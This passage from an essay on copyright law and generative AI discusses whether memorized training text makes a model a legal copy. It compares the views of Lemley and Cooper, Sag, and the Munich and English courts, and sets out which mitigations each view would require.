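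The number of attempts needed to extract a passage also depends on the extraction method. Beam search extends several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable. If a passage with a probability of 0.1% is still far more probable than any alternative, beam search may return it every time. A model could therefore count as lawful at release and as a copy a year later, after someone finds a better way to extract text, even though its parameters haven't changed. Lemley and Cooper accept that whether a model counts as a copy will depend on the model, the work and the state of extraction research.

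Some scholars object that extraction doesn't prove storage, because the user's prompt starts the process. Lemley and Cooper reply that a prompt can affect whether memorized text becomes visible, but a properly designed test rules out the prompt as the source of that text. Their reply seems right about the model, but it doesn't settle how the law should treat the model, and they themselves would prefer a rule about infringing outputs. They suggest that courts could move closer to such a rule by treating a copy that users can't practically reach as too trivial to infringe, or by finding the copy inside the model to be fair use.

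### Outputs under realistic conditions

Sag (2026) presents a similar argument to the New York judge in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*. The brief supports neither side, though OpenAI has quoted it among the filings in favour of fair use. Sag argues that courts should judge whether a use is transformative by what a system outputs under realistic conditions. He relies on earlier cases such as *Authors Guild v. Google*, which concerned Google's scanning of library books. He argues that technical copying that doesn't deliver the author's expression to a new audience is fair use unless it causes significant market harm.

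On this view, the 20 million ChatGPT conversations are better evidence than the millions of prompts that the authors' and publishers' experts designed to provoke copying. But realistic conditions don't always favour the developer. Someone following a tutorial to make a cover version with Suno is using the product realistically and wants the copy. Downloadable models have no central logs, so nobody can count the copies that ordinary users receive.

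### What each view would require

| View | What a developer would have to achieve | Approaches that could do it | Approaches that would not be enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Munich court | No recognizable version of the work in the parameters | Goldfish loss, differential privacy or deleted sinks, where they work | Filters, refusals, Anchored Decoding, sinks only switched off |
| English High Court | A model that does not store the works | The same, and perhaps ordinary training if the model memorizes little | Possibly filters, if the model can recite long passages |
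| Lemley and Cooper | Extraction that takes a great deal of effort | The same, and edits such as Obliviate if the text stays hard to recover | Filters or a copying switch on a model that anyone can download |
| Sag | Few copies in realistic use | Any approach that works in the finished product, including filters | Filters that downstream users remove |

The Munich view is the hardest to satisfy and to enforce. The court inferred storage from outputs, so a filter that blocked every copy would leave the infringement in place but could hide the evidence of it. A claimant would then need access to the weights or some other proof. The court may accept less than complete removal. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that a developer might comply with a mixture of filters, internal rules, licences and retraining.

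Edited models are the most uncertain case. Further training can bring suppressed text back, which suggests that the original weights still held it. But Lemley and Cooper point out that such training changes the weights, so the model that outputs the text is no longer the one the developer released. A court would have to decide whether the further training counts as little effort. The answer could depend on the amount of training and whether the new training text included any of the work.

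Where a model is stored also matters. The Munich court found a reproduction in Germany because servers there held Suno's model. Moving the servers might avoid that finding, but not the court's separate finding that Suno had communicated the works to the German public.

If a model is a copy, everyone who downloads its weights makes another copy. A company that keeps its model on its own servers makes few copies and can argue that its filters prevent users from getting the text. The developer of an open model has neither advantage, so a rule against storage would affect open models most.
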